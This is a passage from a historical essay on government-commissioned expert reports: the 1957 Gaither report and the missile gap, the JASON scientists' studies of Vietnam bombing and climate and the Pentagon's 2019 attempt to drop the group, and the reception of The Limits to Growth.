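Most of the panel's military proposals led to further reports. By about January 30 the Pentagon had to say whether to build more than the 130 ICBMs then planned, whether to order more than three Polaris missile submarines, and whether to install interim missile defenses at SAC bases. Reports on faster alert and wider dispersal were due in April, and others on radar in August. Killian and Robert Cutler, the president's national security assistant, confirmed that the coming year's defense budget did not include the panel's measures.

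At the same meeting, Allen Dulles reported that the Soviet Union had not tested an ICBM since early September. Eisenhower, who said he was "shooting from the hip", guessed that the Soviets were having trouble with their missiles. In his experience, armies tested a weapon more often as it came closer to being ready.

### The leak and the election

By then the report was no longer very secret. On November 25 the White House had belatedly confirmed the panel's existence and membership, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Attack Defences*. On December 20 Chalmers Roberts described the report's main findings in *The Washington Post*. In January Nixon complained to the council that the press accounts were far worse than the report itself.

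The White House kept the report secret but did not repudiate it. James Hagerty, the press secretary, said that Eisenhower would draw on the panel's recommendations, among others, for his State of the Union message, according to The Press (1957), a New Zealand newspaper. Eisenhower maintained that the report's conclusions were no more important than those of other study groups. Kennedy also refused to publish it when he became president. Gwertzman (1973) reported in *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S.* that John Eisenhower, the late president's son, chaired the committee that finally released it. The committee still withheld a few lines in the passage on defense against submarine-launched missiles.

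Because the government withheld the text, the public debate relied on leaks and guesses. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on how the missile gap entered politics. In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington took him to see Allen Dulles, who said the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. An interagency committee investigated and found nothing to support Lanphier's claim. It suspected that his Air Force sources were also counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

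Symington told Eisenhower that the intelligence community was wrong. Eisenhower had good reason to doubt Symington's claim, but he could not explain why without revealing the secret U-2 flights photographing the Soviet Union. The administration's critics therefore heard the alarming forecasts and very little of the evidence against them.

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In October he said on television that Soviet advances in space and missiles would leave the United States behind in decisive weapons for the first few years of the decade. *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, a 2011 Arms Control Association article by the former intelligence official Greg Thielmann, finds that Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend. Thielmann also acknowledges that the intelligence agencies had given Kennedy estimates that they later lowered. Officials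 began to back away from the claim soon after Kennedy took office, and in 1963 he asked for a study of how the episode had happened.

### The forecasts and the count

The forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs began as a forecast of bombers. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts had estimated in the mid-1950s that the Soviet Union would need about 500 long-range bombers to hit its American targets, and assumed that it would build them. CIA economists then worked out from the tail numbers of Soviet bombers that the factory was making them in batches of five, rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed. The bomber forecast collapsed just as the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The new estimate, issued five days after Eisenhower heard the Gaither panel, applied the same figure of 500 to missiles, and Kaplan found no hard evidence for it.

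The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains an internal review from 1968, calls the December 1957 estimate the greatest overestimate of all. The table compares it with later forecasts for the same two dates and with the number of launchers American intelligence eventually counted. The 1957 figure is for operational missiles, and the others are for missiles deployed on launchers.

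| Forecast issued | CIA or agreed figure for mid-1961 | Air Force figure for mid-1961 | CIA or agreed figure for mid-1963 | Air Force figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | – | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | about 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
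| Later count | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Part of the problem in earlier years was that officials compared the missiles the Soviet Union could build with the ones the United States planned to build. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the new estimates were based on what the Soviets would probably do. They were still far too high, so confusing capability with likelihood can't be the whole explanation.

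The first Soviet ICBM worked well in tests, but it was enormous and awkward to fuel. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model. The analysts assumed that a country with a working missile would deploy it widely. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) reproduces the estimate that the first model's final total was four launchers, all at one site.

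Analysts had also struggled to interpret the lack of launch sites in their photographs. The U-2 had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so they concluded that the photographs did not rule out missiles. That reasoning is sound when coverage is thin but gets weaker as coverage improves. If a country had ten launch sites scattered at random and cameras had searched half the likely ground, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in a thousand.

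In August 1959 a panel of outside missile experts advising Allen Dulles came closer to the truth. They had expected at least 20 Soviet ICBM tests since the previous November, but there had been only 15. They concluded that the program was moving at a "deliberate" pace, though they still thought 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962. The Army's and Navy's forecasts were the lowest and the most accurate. Many officials discounted them because both services competed with the Air Force for money, but the Air Force had just as strong an interest in a high forecast.

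The answer came from new sources. A satellite returned its first film of the Soviet Union in August 1960. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, said Khrushchev was bluffing about having a great missile force, and that summer's satellite photographs showed only a few sites. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the September estimate that followed. Unlike all the earlier forecasts, its forecast for mid-1963 turned out to be right. American intelligence had already been right about medium-range missiles, and the same document confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for them, most within reach of Europe.

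### Missiles, bombers and shelters

The Gaither panel's missile warning was wrong about the timing. The panel expected a significant Soviet ICBM force by 1959, but Thielmann dates the first Soviet missile on combat duty to January 1960. The United States had put its first ICBM into service in September 1959 and never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. In September 1961, most of the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet force was only a limited threat to American nuclear forces. By then, the period the panel had considered most dangerous was almost over, and the Soviet Union had never had enough missiles to exploit it.

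The panel did better on the bombers because it was describing American forces and could check with the people who ran them. Sprague's information came from SAC, and nobody at the November meetings disputed it. An alert force was also worth having however many missiles Moscow built. This doesn't show that an attack was likely, and the panel had noticed that the Soviet Union was building few long-range bombers and apparently could not refuel its medium ones in the air.

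No attack ever tested the panel's claim that shelters would save tens of millions of lives. The claim depended on assumptions about an attack and what survivors could do afterwards, and the panel admitted that "far too little" was known about how industry would recover. Eisenhower doubted that a society could outlive such losses, but that was also a guess. Kennedy later asked Congress for large sums for fallout shelters and did not get them.

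The panel's hopes for other defenses look worse. It thought the country could have a highly effective air defense by 1963 and wanted missile defenses for cities as soon as possible. By 1976, as the Joint Committee on Defense Production noted in its foreword, the government had drastically cut air defense, and a treaty limited missile defense. The committee also accused the panel of having "entirely neglected" arms control in this area. That is too harsh for the report as a whole, because the panel ended its timetable by stressing the need for a dependable agreement to limit arms.

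### How much the report changed

Historians disagree about the report's influence partly because they measure different things. The 1976 committee ranked it among the most influential documents in modern American strategic thinking, yet found that it had no immediate effect on strategic programs or civil defense beyond a slight rise in military spending. The publisher of Snead's history credits the report with a much greater effect. Thielmann focuses on the public debate, where the report was useful to Democrats running for president. These views are compatible if the report influenced the debate about defense more than it influenced Eisenhower's budget.

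The Gaither report's effect on weapons programs is hard to isolate. The panel had put existing plans at 80 ICBMs and 60 intermediate-range missiles, and by mid-January the Pentagon was working with figures of 130 and 120. The report may have contributed to this apparent increase, but Sputnik had also put pressure on the government to build more missiles, and the two sets of figures may not count the same things. Kennedy later built up many of the forces the panel had wanted, which shows that his aims resembled its advice but not that he was following it.

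The best evidence that the Gaither report influenced policy concerns the bombers. Kaplan credits the report and RAND's 1956 study with helping to persuade Air Force leaders to disperse their aircraft and keep some in the air. But SAC already had an alert plan, which the panel had urged it to carry out promptly, and Kaplan thinks the generals acted only once they saw that dispersal and airborne alert would justify a larger force. They rejected the panel's proposal for hardened aircraft shelters. Officers said the shelters could cost $10 billion or more and might not protect the planes from radiation, but Kaplan suspects they feared that well-protected bombers would weaken the case for dispersal and airborne alert.

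## The JASON scientists on Vietnam and carbon dioxide, and their dismissals, 1966 to the present

The Gaither panel disbanded after one report, but JASON, a group of academic scientists, has advised the US government since 1960. Its sponsors can therefore dismiss the group as well as reject its advice. Mecklin (2019), in *Why did Defense end its contract with the legendary Jason group?*, traces the group to the physicist John Wheeler, who wanted a few dozen leading academics to give the government blunt advice. All the original members were physicists, including Freeman Dyson and several future Nobel laureates. They named the group after the hero of the Greek myth.

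JASON members keep their university jobs and meet in June and July to work on questions from government agencies. Their reasons for joining, according to Mecklin, included patriotism, access to secrets, the pleasure of a hard puzzle and the pay, which was $850 a day in 2006. They choose new members themselves. The group has been especially good at finding fatal flaws in other people's ideas, which members call "lemon detection".

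Aftergood (2019) reports in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* that a nonprofit company managed JASON under an open-ended contract with the Pentagon. Any agency could commission a study by adding a task order, in effect a small contract for that study. The Department of Agriculture sponsored a 2016 report on crop production and later refused to release the unclassified report, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations.

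### Bombing North Vietnam

In early 1966 scientists from Harvard and MIT offered to look for technical ways to limit the war in Vietnam, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted. They worked that summer with JASON, then a division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit Pentagon contractor. Officials from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House briefed them. Most of what the public knows about their reports comes from the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war.

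One report examined Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign that had begun in March 1965 and was partly meant to reduce the flow of men and supplies to the South. The scientists found that by July 1966 the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. Infiltration had increased that year.

They explained that North Vietnam was a farming country with little industry worth bombing, and that its weapons came mainly from the Soviet Union and China, whose aid had more than made up for the damage. The forces in the South needed so few outside supplies that moving them took only a small part of the transport network's capacity. If a network can carry ten times what an army needs, bombers can destroy 80 percent of that capacity and the army will still get twice what it needs.

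The Air Force usually answered that politicians had put too many targets off limits. The scientists accepted that the restrictions had made the bombing less effective, but they did not think lifting them, or mining the harbors, would change the result. They found no sign that the bombing had weakened North Vietnam's will to fight. They could not say what level of bombing would achieve the campaign's aims, or whether any feasible level would.

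### The barrier

The scientists proposed an alternative, a barrier of mines and sensors below the border between North and South Vietnam and across the trails through Laos. Aircraft would scatter small mines and acoustic sensors, other aircraft would pick up the sensors' signals, and bombers would attack whatever had set off the sensors. The scientists estimated that the barrier would cost about $800 million a year. They warned that the North Vietnamese would learn to cope with it, perhaps quickly, so the designers would have to keep changing it.

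McNamara used both reports. In September 1966 he put Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird in charge of building a barrier. In October he advised President Lyndon Johnson to build it and to stop increasing the bombing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to limiting the bombing, and Johnson approved more targets in 1967. A second JASON study that December again found that the bombing had no measurable effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war.

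The barrier the military built differed from the design. In 1967, Marines began building a line of fortified posts near the border, which the press called the McNamara Line, but they never finished it. In Laos, aircraft dropped sensors that sent signals to a computer center in Thailand, under a program later known as Igloo White. The sensors helped defend the Marine base at Khe Sanh in 1968, but they did not close the trails. In 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed huge numbers of trucks, but the CIA heavily discounted its figures.

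JASON was therefore right about the bombing and at best partly right about the barrier it proposed instead, but the barrier had much more influence. McNamara already doubted the bombing, and the barrier gave him an alternative to offer the president, whereas acting on JASON's finding about the bombing would have meant the Air Force and Navy giving up a campaign they were running.

### Tactical nuclear weapons

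In 1967 four JASON members, Dyson, Weinberg, Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright, studied whether the United States should use tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for use on or near a battlefield) in Southeast Asia. Dyson later said he had been alarmed to hear a military man suggest throwing one in now and then to keep the other side guessing.

The four men set ethics aside and argued mostly in military terms, assuming that the war stayed within the region. They first argued that troops moving in small groups under forest were poor targets for American nuclear weapons, and that trees knocked across a trail by a blast could be cleared. Matching the bombing of the North would have taken about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year.

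They then considered what would happen if the enemy responded with nuclear weapons of its own, which the Soviet Union or China might supply. American forces depended on a few large bases and ports, which were much better nuclear targets than anything the guerrillas had. The scientists concluded that using nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage if only the Americans did so, and would be a serious military mistake if the enemy could do the same.

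No evidence has emerged that the study changed a decision. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but Johnson had many other reasons not to, and the public could not read the study until 2003. Mecklin notes that critics attacked it and other JASON work on Vietnam on ethical grounds, and that some of the scientists later agreed. Critics could also object that an analysis without ethics would have had to recommend the weapons if the calculations had favored them. The scientists could answer that a moral argument would not have persuaded the officers they were worried about.

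The public learned about JASON's part in the barrier in June 1971, when newspapers published the Pentagon Papers. In 1972 protesters occupied a physics building at Columbia University, where several members worked, and disrupted members' lectures in Europe. These critics did not accept a scientist who had helped design a battlefield as a neutral adviser, whatever he had written about the bombing. In 1973 JASON moved from the Institute for Defense Analyses to the Stanford Research Institute, later SRI International, and took on more work outside defense.

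### The 1979 climate study

JASON's best-known civilian study began without a client. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) recounts that several members became interested in climate and held a two-day meeting in Colorado in 1977. The finished report, *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate* (MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues, 1979), carries the Department of Energy's name.

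The people who wrote the study were mostly physicists new to the subject. They cheerfully admitted that every expert who had briefed them knew far more than they did. They also admitted that they had hoped to show that biology did not matter, but three biologists talked them out of it.

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation that would otherwise carry heat from the ground into space. MacDonald and colleagues calculated the effect of doubling its concentration from 332 to 664 parts per million. They first assumed that incoming sunlight and outgoing heat balance at every point on Earth. A "gray" model, which ignores differences between infrared wavelengths, gave 2.8°C of warming. A model that divided the infrared into nine bands gave 3.8°C.

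They next let heat move from the equator toward the poles, and let the ground absorb more sunlight as snow and ice retreated. This version, the JASON Climate Model, gave an average warming of 2.4°C, with only 0.7°C at the equator but 10 to 12°C at the poles. The JASON scientists acknowledged that it handled clouds poorly and ignored the differences between the two hemispheres. But they were reassured that a much more detailed computer simulation by Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald had given a similar average, 2.9°C.

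The date when carbon dioxide in the air would double depended on how fast fuel use grew. The air held about 702 billion metric tons of carbon, and roughly half of what people emitted stayed there, so doubling it would take emissions of about 1,400 billion tons. The world had emitted 5.5 billion tons in 1978. If annual emissions kept growing by 4.3 percent a year, as they had for three decades, cumulative emissions would reach 1,400 billion tons in about 2035. Slower growth after 2000 would delay the doubling to between 2040 and 2060.

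MacDonald and colleagues expected 2 to 3°C of warming by the middle of the twenty-first century. They were most worried about the West Antarctic ice sheet, which rests on ground below sea level and could break up quickly. Melting all of it would raise the seas by five meters. They asked for a large research program and for policymakers' "continued attention", but not for cuts in fuel use. Nierenberg and colleagues quote a passage, which they attribute to the same report, saying it was not yet time for "far-reaching actions".

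### The Charney panel checks the answer

The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent assessment of the studies that predicted warming. The academy gave the job to nine scientists under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, who met for five days in July 1979. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, the report by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, names the White House office in its preface as the source of the request. Nierenberg and colleagues write instead that Gordon MacDonald, who had led the JASON study, published an article in *The Washington Post* that prompted Senator Abraham Ribicoff to approach the academy. Both may have happened, but the panel's own preface is better evidence of who made the formal request.

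Charney and colleagues started with the extra heat that doubled carbon dioxide would trap, ΔQ, which they put at about 4 watts per square meter. The warming is then

ΔT = ΔQ / λ

where λ is the extra heat that Earth loses for each degree it warms. For a simple radiating body λ is about 4, so the warming would be 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. This cuts λ to about 2 and doubles the warming to 2°C. Melting snow and ice expose darker ground and bring λ down to about 1.7, for a warming of 2.4°C.

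The panel based its final estimate mainly on detailed simulations by two groups, one led by Manabe and the other by James Hansen of NASA. It judged that Manabe's models underestimated some feedbacks and Hansen's overestimated them, so it took 2°C from Manabe's results as the lower bound and 3.5°C from Hansen's as the upper. It then lowered the bottom by 0.5°C and raised the top by 1°C, mostly because of clouds. The panel called its reasons for using the two sets of results as bounds "at best informed guesses".

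| Estimate for doubled carbon dioxide | Warming |
|---|---|
| JASON, gray model | 2.8°C |
| JASON, nine-band model | 3.8°C |
| JASON Climate Model | 2.4°C |
| JASON, overall expectation | 2 to 3°C |
| Charney panel | 1.5 to 4.5°C, most likely near 3°C |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C likely, best estimate 3°C |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, gives the same central estimate as Charney's panel did 42 years earlier. JASON's range was a little low and too narrow.

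JASON may also have been partly lucky. Charney and colleagues found that the JASON scientists' estimate of the trapped heat, 6 to 8 watts, was 1.5 to 2 times too high. If JASON used that figure to get 2.4°C, λ in its model was between 2.5 and 3.3, well above the panel's 1.7. The model would then have had too much heating and too little feedback, and these errors would have partly canceled out. JASON also projected more polar warming than the panel's simulations, which peaked at between 4 and 8°C.

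Both groups' dates for a doubling of carbon dioxide now look too early. The JASON scientists calculated that with 4.3 percent annual growth, the world would emit 34 billion tons of carbon in 2025, which they called a probable upper limit. Actual emissions from fossil fuels that year were about 10 billion tons, and the carbon dioxide concentration had risen by less than a third. Charney's panel estimated that doubling would come in about 2030 if fuel use grew 4 percent a year, but pointed out that constant fuel use would delay it until well into the twenty-second century.

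Unlike JASON, the panel also warned that the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so people might not notice it until a large change was unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy's Climate Research Board, wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

### The 1983 report and the quarrel over it

The warning was awkward for President Jimmy Carter, who in July 1979 proposed spending $88 billion to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. Such fuels release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, the White House science office asked in October for another study, before it had examined Charney's report. The Climate Research Board was also unhappy, mainly with the panel's hurried procedures.

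In April 1980 Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, read a draft report on carbon dioxide by the Council on Environmental Quality, another White House office. He called it "a serious disservice to the public" to raise widespread concern about such uncertain hazards in the middle of an energy crisis. Nobody in the White House had shown that Charney's warming estimate was wrong. The council revised the report and published it in January 1981, months after Congress had passed the energy law.

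The same law ordered a full study by the National Academy. William Nierenberg, the director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, who had co-written the JASON report, chaired the study. In *Changing Climate* (1983), his committee kept Charney's range, though it thought the lower half more likely, and did not recommend immediate changes in energy policy.

In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused Nierenberg of playing down the danger. They argued that by 1980 scientists were beginning to agree on the need to limit carbon dioxide. In their account, Nierenberg wrote the summary and conclusions to favor the committee's economists over its physical scientists, partly because he believed people would easily adapt and partly for political reasons.

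Nicolas Nierenberg, the chairman's son, and two co-authors replied in 2010 that the committee's members had divided the work by expertise and adopted the conclusions jointly. They argued that it was implausible that some of the most distinguished scientists of the time had signed a report they disagreed with. They also denied that there had been a consensus for action. A more alarming report by the Environmental Protection Agency had likewise concluded that no short-term change in energy policy was possible.

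The defenders are right that the 1983 committee did not contradict the earlier studies by proposing no limits on fuel use, since neither JASON nor Charney's panel had proposed any. The signatures are weaker evidence, because committee members often sign a summary whose emphasis they dislike, especially when their own chapters appear unchanged behind it. Later estimates also do not support the committee's preference for the lower half of the range, since the best estimate is still 3°C.

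### Two dismissals

No sponsor formally repudiated the climate study. The government's quarrels with JASON were over control of the group. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which then oversaw JASON, tried to choose its new members, and the group refused. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) reports that the dispute ended with a new arrangement in which the nonprofit MITRE Corporation managed JASON and answered directly to the Pentagon's research and engineering chief.

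That office dropped the group in 2019. It had begun arranging a new five-year contract the previous November and had already taken bids. On March 28, three days before the old contract ran out, it canceled the competition and offered to pay for one study. The news came out on April 9, when Representative Jim Cooper raised it at a hearing. An official familiar with the contract told Aftergood that he did not know the reason.

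Pentagon spokeswoman Heather Babb told Defense News that the research office now needed only one study, and that the change made "the most economic sense for the department". She said the Pentagon still wanted independent advice. By then JASON was also working for civilian agencies, and it had reported on AI in 2017.

The official reason explains why the research office might want a smaller contract, but not why it closed the arrangement to other agencies, which used it to order their own studies. Aftergood, who worked at the Federation of American Scientists, saw a wider trend of agencies limiting independent advice. He also speculated, according to Physics World, that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a role. Nobody has produced a document connecting the cancellation to a particular finding. A former intelligence official told Defense News that people were imagining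 a sinister motive, and that the one JASON study the official had come across "didn't really represent reality".

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, wanted JASON's help with the stockpile, so on April 25 it offered to keep the group going with an eight-month contract starting in June. On May 3 members of both parties in both houses of Congress wrote to the Pentagon that the cancellation could damage national security. FAS commented that there was no point in forcing an uninterested office to remain the sponsor when others wanted to take over.

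Congress took much the same view, and in its defense law for 2020 it told the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON. FAS reported that lawmakers expected the acquisition office to manage it instead of the research office. Congress also ordered JASON studies of electronic warfare and of a replacement for a nuclear warhead. The Pentagon asked for no money for JASON in its next budget, but the House added $3 million.

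In November 2020 the Pentagon confirmed that it would keep JASON, Levinson reported in *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*. In 2021 it gave MITRE a contract worth up to $47 million that covered JASON's management and studies, according to Defense Daily.

JASON was still at work in 2026, with about 70 members. In May the Pentagon began looking for an organization to manage the group after MITRE's contract expired on August 27, according to *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a page on the government contracts database HigherGov. The Pentagon planned to consider only research centers with close ties to the government or to universities, because of "the need for unbiased research". A separate $7 million order pays MITRE to support JASON until the end of February 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026).

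## The Limits to Growth and the Global 2000 report, 1972 to the present

No government commissioned *The Limits to Growth*, so none could disown it. The Club of Rome, an informal group of about seventy scientists, industrialists and economists, commissioned the study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for it. The publisher, Potomac Associates, still included a disclaimer that the views in its books were the authors' own, although publishing them implied belief in their "basic importance and validity".

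*The Limits to Growth* has sold 10 million copies, according to *Computation and the Human Predicament* in American Scientist, and many people know it for predictions it does not contain. Its reception shows that a warning can get a false reputation even when a sponsor does nothing to discredit it.

### How World3 produces a collapse

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) used a computer model, World3, to study how population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution affect one another. World3 was based on a simpler model by MIT professor Jay Forrester. It treats the world as a single unit with one average population, one general resource and one class of long-lived pollutants. It has no countries, trade balances or wars.

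Two reinforcing loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, and more factories make more machines for new factories. Deaths and equipment wear counteract these loops. Growth also uses up resources and creates pollution, which harms health and harvests. Farms come to depend on industry for fertilizer and machinery.

Delays turn growth into overshoot. If people reacted at once as they neared a limit, the population could level off below it. But some carcinogens take 20 years to cause visible disease, and a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after average family size has fallen below the replacement level. By the time growth stops, the world is past the limit and may have lowered that limit by using up resources.

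The "standard run" assumes that the relationships of 1900 to 1970 continue without major change. In 1970 the model still has about 95 percent of the resources it had in 1900, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. As industry grows and mines run down, extraction takes more and more capital, until investment can no longer replace worn-out equipment. Industry then shrinks, along with farming and medicine. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as more people die.

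The team then tried various technical improvements, but growth still ended before 2100 in every run.

| Changes to the standard run | What stops growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new materials to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, and a cut in pollution per unit of output to a quarter | Food shortage |
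| The same, and twice the crop yields | Pollution |
| Recycling, pollution control and birth control that prevents all unwanted births, but no increase in yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Depletion, pollution and food shortage at once |

These improvements happen once, but growth continues. If industry grows by 7 percent a year, it doubles in about ten years and quadruples in about twenty, so total pollution returns to its level before the cut to a quarter. The model settled into a stable state only when the team also stopped growth deliberately, by holding births equal to deaths and new investment equal to depreciation.

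Meadows and colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". They left the vertical scales off their graphs and called the exact timing of events meaningless. They compared the problem to throwing a ball upward, where anyone can predict that the ball will slow down and fall, but predicting how high it will go takes much better information. They also thought the model stopped being valid once a collapse began, because people would then change their behavior.

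*The Limits to Growth* is less cautious elsewhere. It says that without a major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", and that the most probable result is a sudden and uncontrollable decline. This can fairly be read as a conditional forecast, though about a century rather than any particular year.

### How gold came to run out in 1981

The dates that made the book notorious come from a table of nineteen minerals and fuels. For each one, the table gives the number of years that known reserves would last at the current rate of use, *s*, and the yearly growth rate of use, *r*. If current use is *U*, the reserves are *sU*. Total use over *T* years of steady growth is *U*(e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*. Setting this equal to *sU* and solving for *T* gives

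*T* = ln(1 + *rs*) / *r*

For gold, *s* is 11 and *r* is 0.041, so *T* is ln(1.451)/0.041, or about 9 years. With five times the reserves, *s* is 55 and *T* is about 29 years. When use is growing, even huge discoveries add fewer years of supply than their size suggests. Known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years at constant use, but only 95 years with use growing by 2.6 percent a year. At that growth rate, five times the reserves would have lasted 154 years.

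In 1989 the science writer Ronald Bailey claimed in *Forbes* that *The Limits to Growth* had predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981 and of other materials soon after. The dates are 1972 plus the lifetimes in the third column of the table below.

| Material | Years at constant use | Years with growing use | Years with growing use and five times the reserves | Supposed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
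| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 | 1981 |
| Mercury | 13 | 13 | 41 | 1985 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 | 1987 |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 | 50 | 1990 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 | 1992 |

This reading assumes that nobody would find any more ore. *The Limits to Growth* did not make that assumption. It said that a resource's real availability would depend on ore grades, mining technology, substitutes and other factors. World3 used a much larger stock, enough for 250 years at constant use. If use grew by 4 percent a year, that stock would last about 60 years, until around 2030.

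Friendlier summaries also misstate the book's timeline. *The Club of Rome on “The Limits to Growth” (1972)*, from German History in Documents and Images, introduces an extract by stating that the study expected the world's resources to be "exhausted within a half century" unless people turned to conservation. The book allowed up to a hundred years for growth to reach its limits, and did not claim that all resources would be exhausted by then.

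*The Limits to Growth* deserves some of the blame. It described the growing-use figure as the "probable lifetime" of each resource if consumption kept growing at the same rate, and even its allowance for five times the known reserves was too small for gold. Its table listed known gold reserves equal to about 11,000 metric tons, and miners have since produced roughly ten times that amount. Known reserves are a poor guide to how much the ground holds, because companies prove new reserves when prices and methods make it worthwhile.

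### Prices, technology and the critics

Many of the first reviews were scornful. Purvis, in *The Limits to Growth*, quotes the economist Wilfred Beckerman, who called the report "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense", and a *New York Times* review that summed it up as "Garbage In, Garbage Out". Other critics examined the equations.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, attacked Forrester's earlier model in a 1973 article, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He wrote that none of its relationships came from actual data or empirical studies. For example, he plotted birth rates against national income in several countries and showed that the model's curve looked nothing like the data.

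Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had misread the curve. The curve showed the effect of living standards alone, but the countries in his data also differed in food supply, crowding and pollution. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends the book in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), reports that birth rates from the full model had roughly the right pattern. Forrester and his colleagues seem to have been right about the curve. That does not answer the larger complaint, because a model can reproduce a broad pattern with the wrong equations, and neither team had estimated its equations statistically.

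Nordhaus returned to the subject when three of the book's authors published a sequel with much the same model. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, worked out how much technological progress a growing economy needs to escape decline. In his simplified economy, population grows at a rate *n*, people use up a fraction *μ* of the remaining resources each year, and technology improves at a rate *h*. Output per person grows as long as

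*h* > (1 − *ω* − *δ*)*n* + *λμ*

where *ω*, *δ* and *λ* are the shares of labor, capital and natural resources in output. Nordhaus used shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, with population growing by 1 percent a year and resources shrinking by 0.5 percent. Technology then has to improve by only 0.25 percent a year, and the historical rate in rich countries was 1 to 2 percent. With no progress at all, output per person in this economy would fall by about a quarter in a century. With progress of 1 percent a year, it would grow to about two and a half times its starting level.

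*The Limits to Growth* could not show this, because its runs added improvements once instead of letting them accumulate. But Nordhaus's result also depends on the assumption that labor and capital can always replace scarce resources. If each unit of output needs a minimum amount of a resource that technology cannot reduce, the economy must eventually shrink along with the supply. Nordhaus acknowledged this, writing that the disagreement was ultimately about facts and that even a perfect price system can signal absolute scarcity "but cannot prevent it".

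Nordhaus gave pollution as one such case. He calculated that if a doubling of carbon dioxide would be catastrophic, and nobody could reduce emissions per unit of output, the world could emit at most about 7.5 billion tons of carbon a year, a quarter more than it emitted at the time. Fossil fuels alone now produce more than that. Emissions per unit of output have since fallen, but his example suggests that the book's argument is stronger for pollution, which usually has no market price, than for metals.

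*Models of Doom* (1973), by the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, is the most carefully argued rebuttal of *The Limits to Growth*, according to American Scientist. When the Sussex researchers let resource supplies and pollution control improve by a percent or two every year in the model, the collapse receded. One of them, Christopher Freeman, called the original work "Malthus with a computer", after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that population tends to outgrow the food supply.

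According to its catalogue entry, Cole's *Models of doom* included a reply by Meadows and colleagues. They had already given their main answer to technological optimists in 1972, arguing that new technology is neither automatic nor free. It needs factories, energy and materials from the same finite world, and each gain tends to cost more than the last. To raise world food production by 34 percent between 1951 and 1966, farmers had to increase their yearly spending on tractors by 63 percent and their investment in nitrate fertilizers by 146 percent. These rising costs are a good reason to doubt that progress will continue indefinitely, but they do not justify leaving continuous progress out of the model.

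The economist Robert Solow objected that models like the one in *The Limits to Growth* left out the role of prices. In a passage that Spodek reproduces in *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth who may have actually read*, Solow noted that nothing in such models makes people cut their consumption "gradually and in advance" as a resource runs low. In a market, scarcity raises the price, so buyers economize and look for substitutes.

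World3 does have something like a price, because poorer ores take more capital to extract. The team had built a separate model of chromium with rising prices and substitutes. In it, mining lasted 125 years, and doubling the reserves extended this only to 145. But by then other materials had replaced chromium in 60 percent of its original uses. A world that switches materials this way need not collapse when one becomes expensive, but World3 had only one general resource, so it could not represent the switch.

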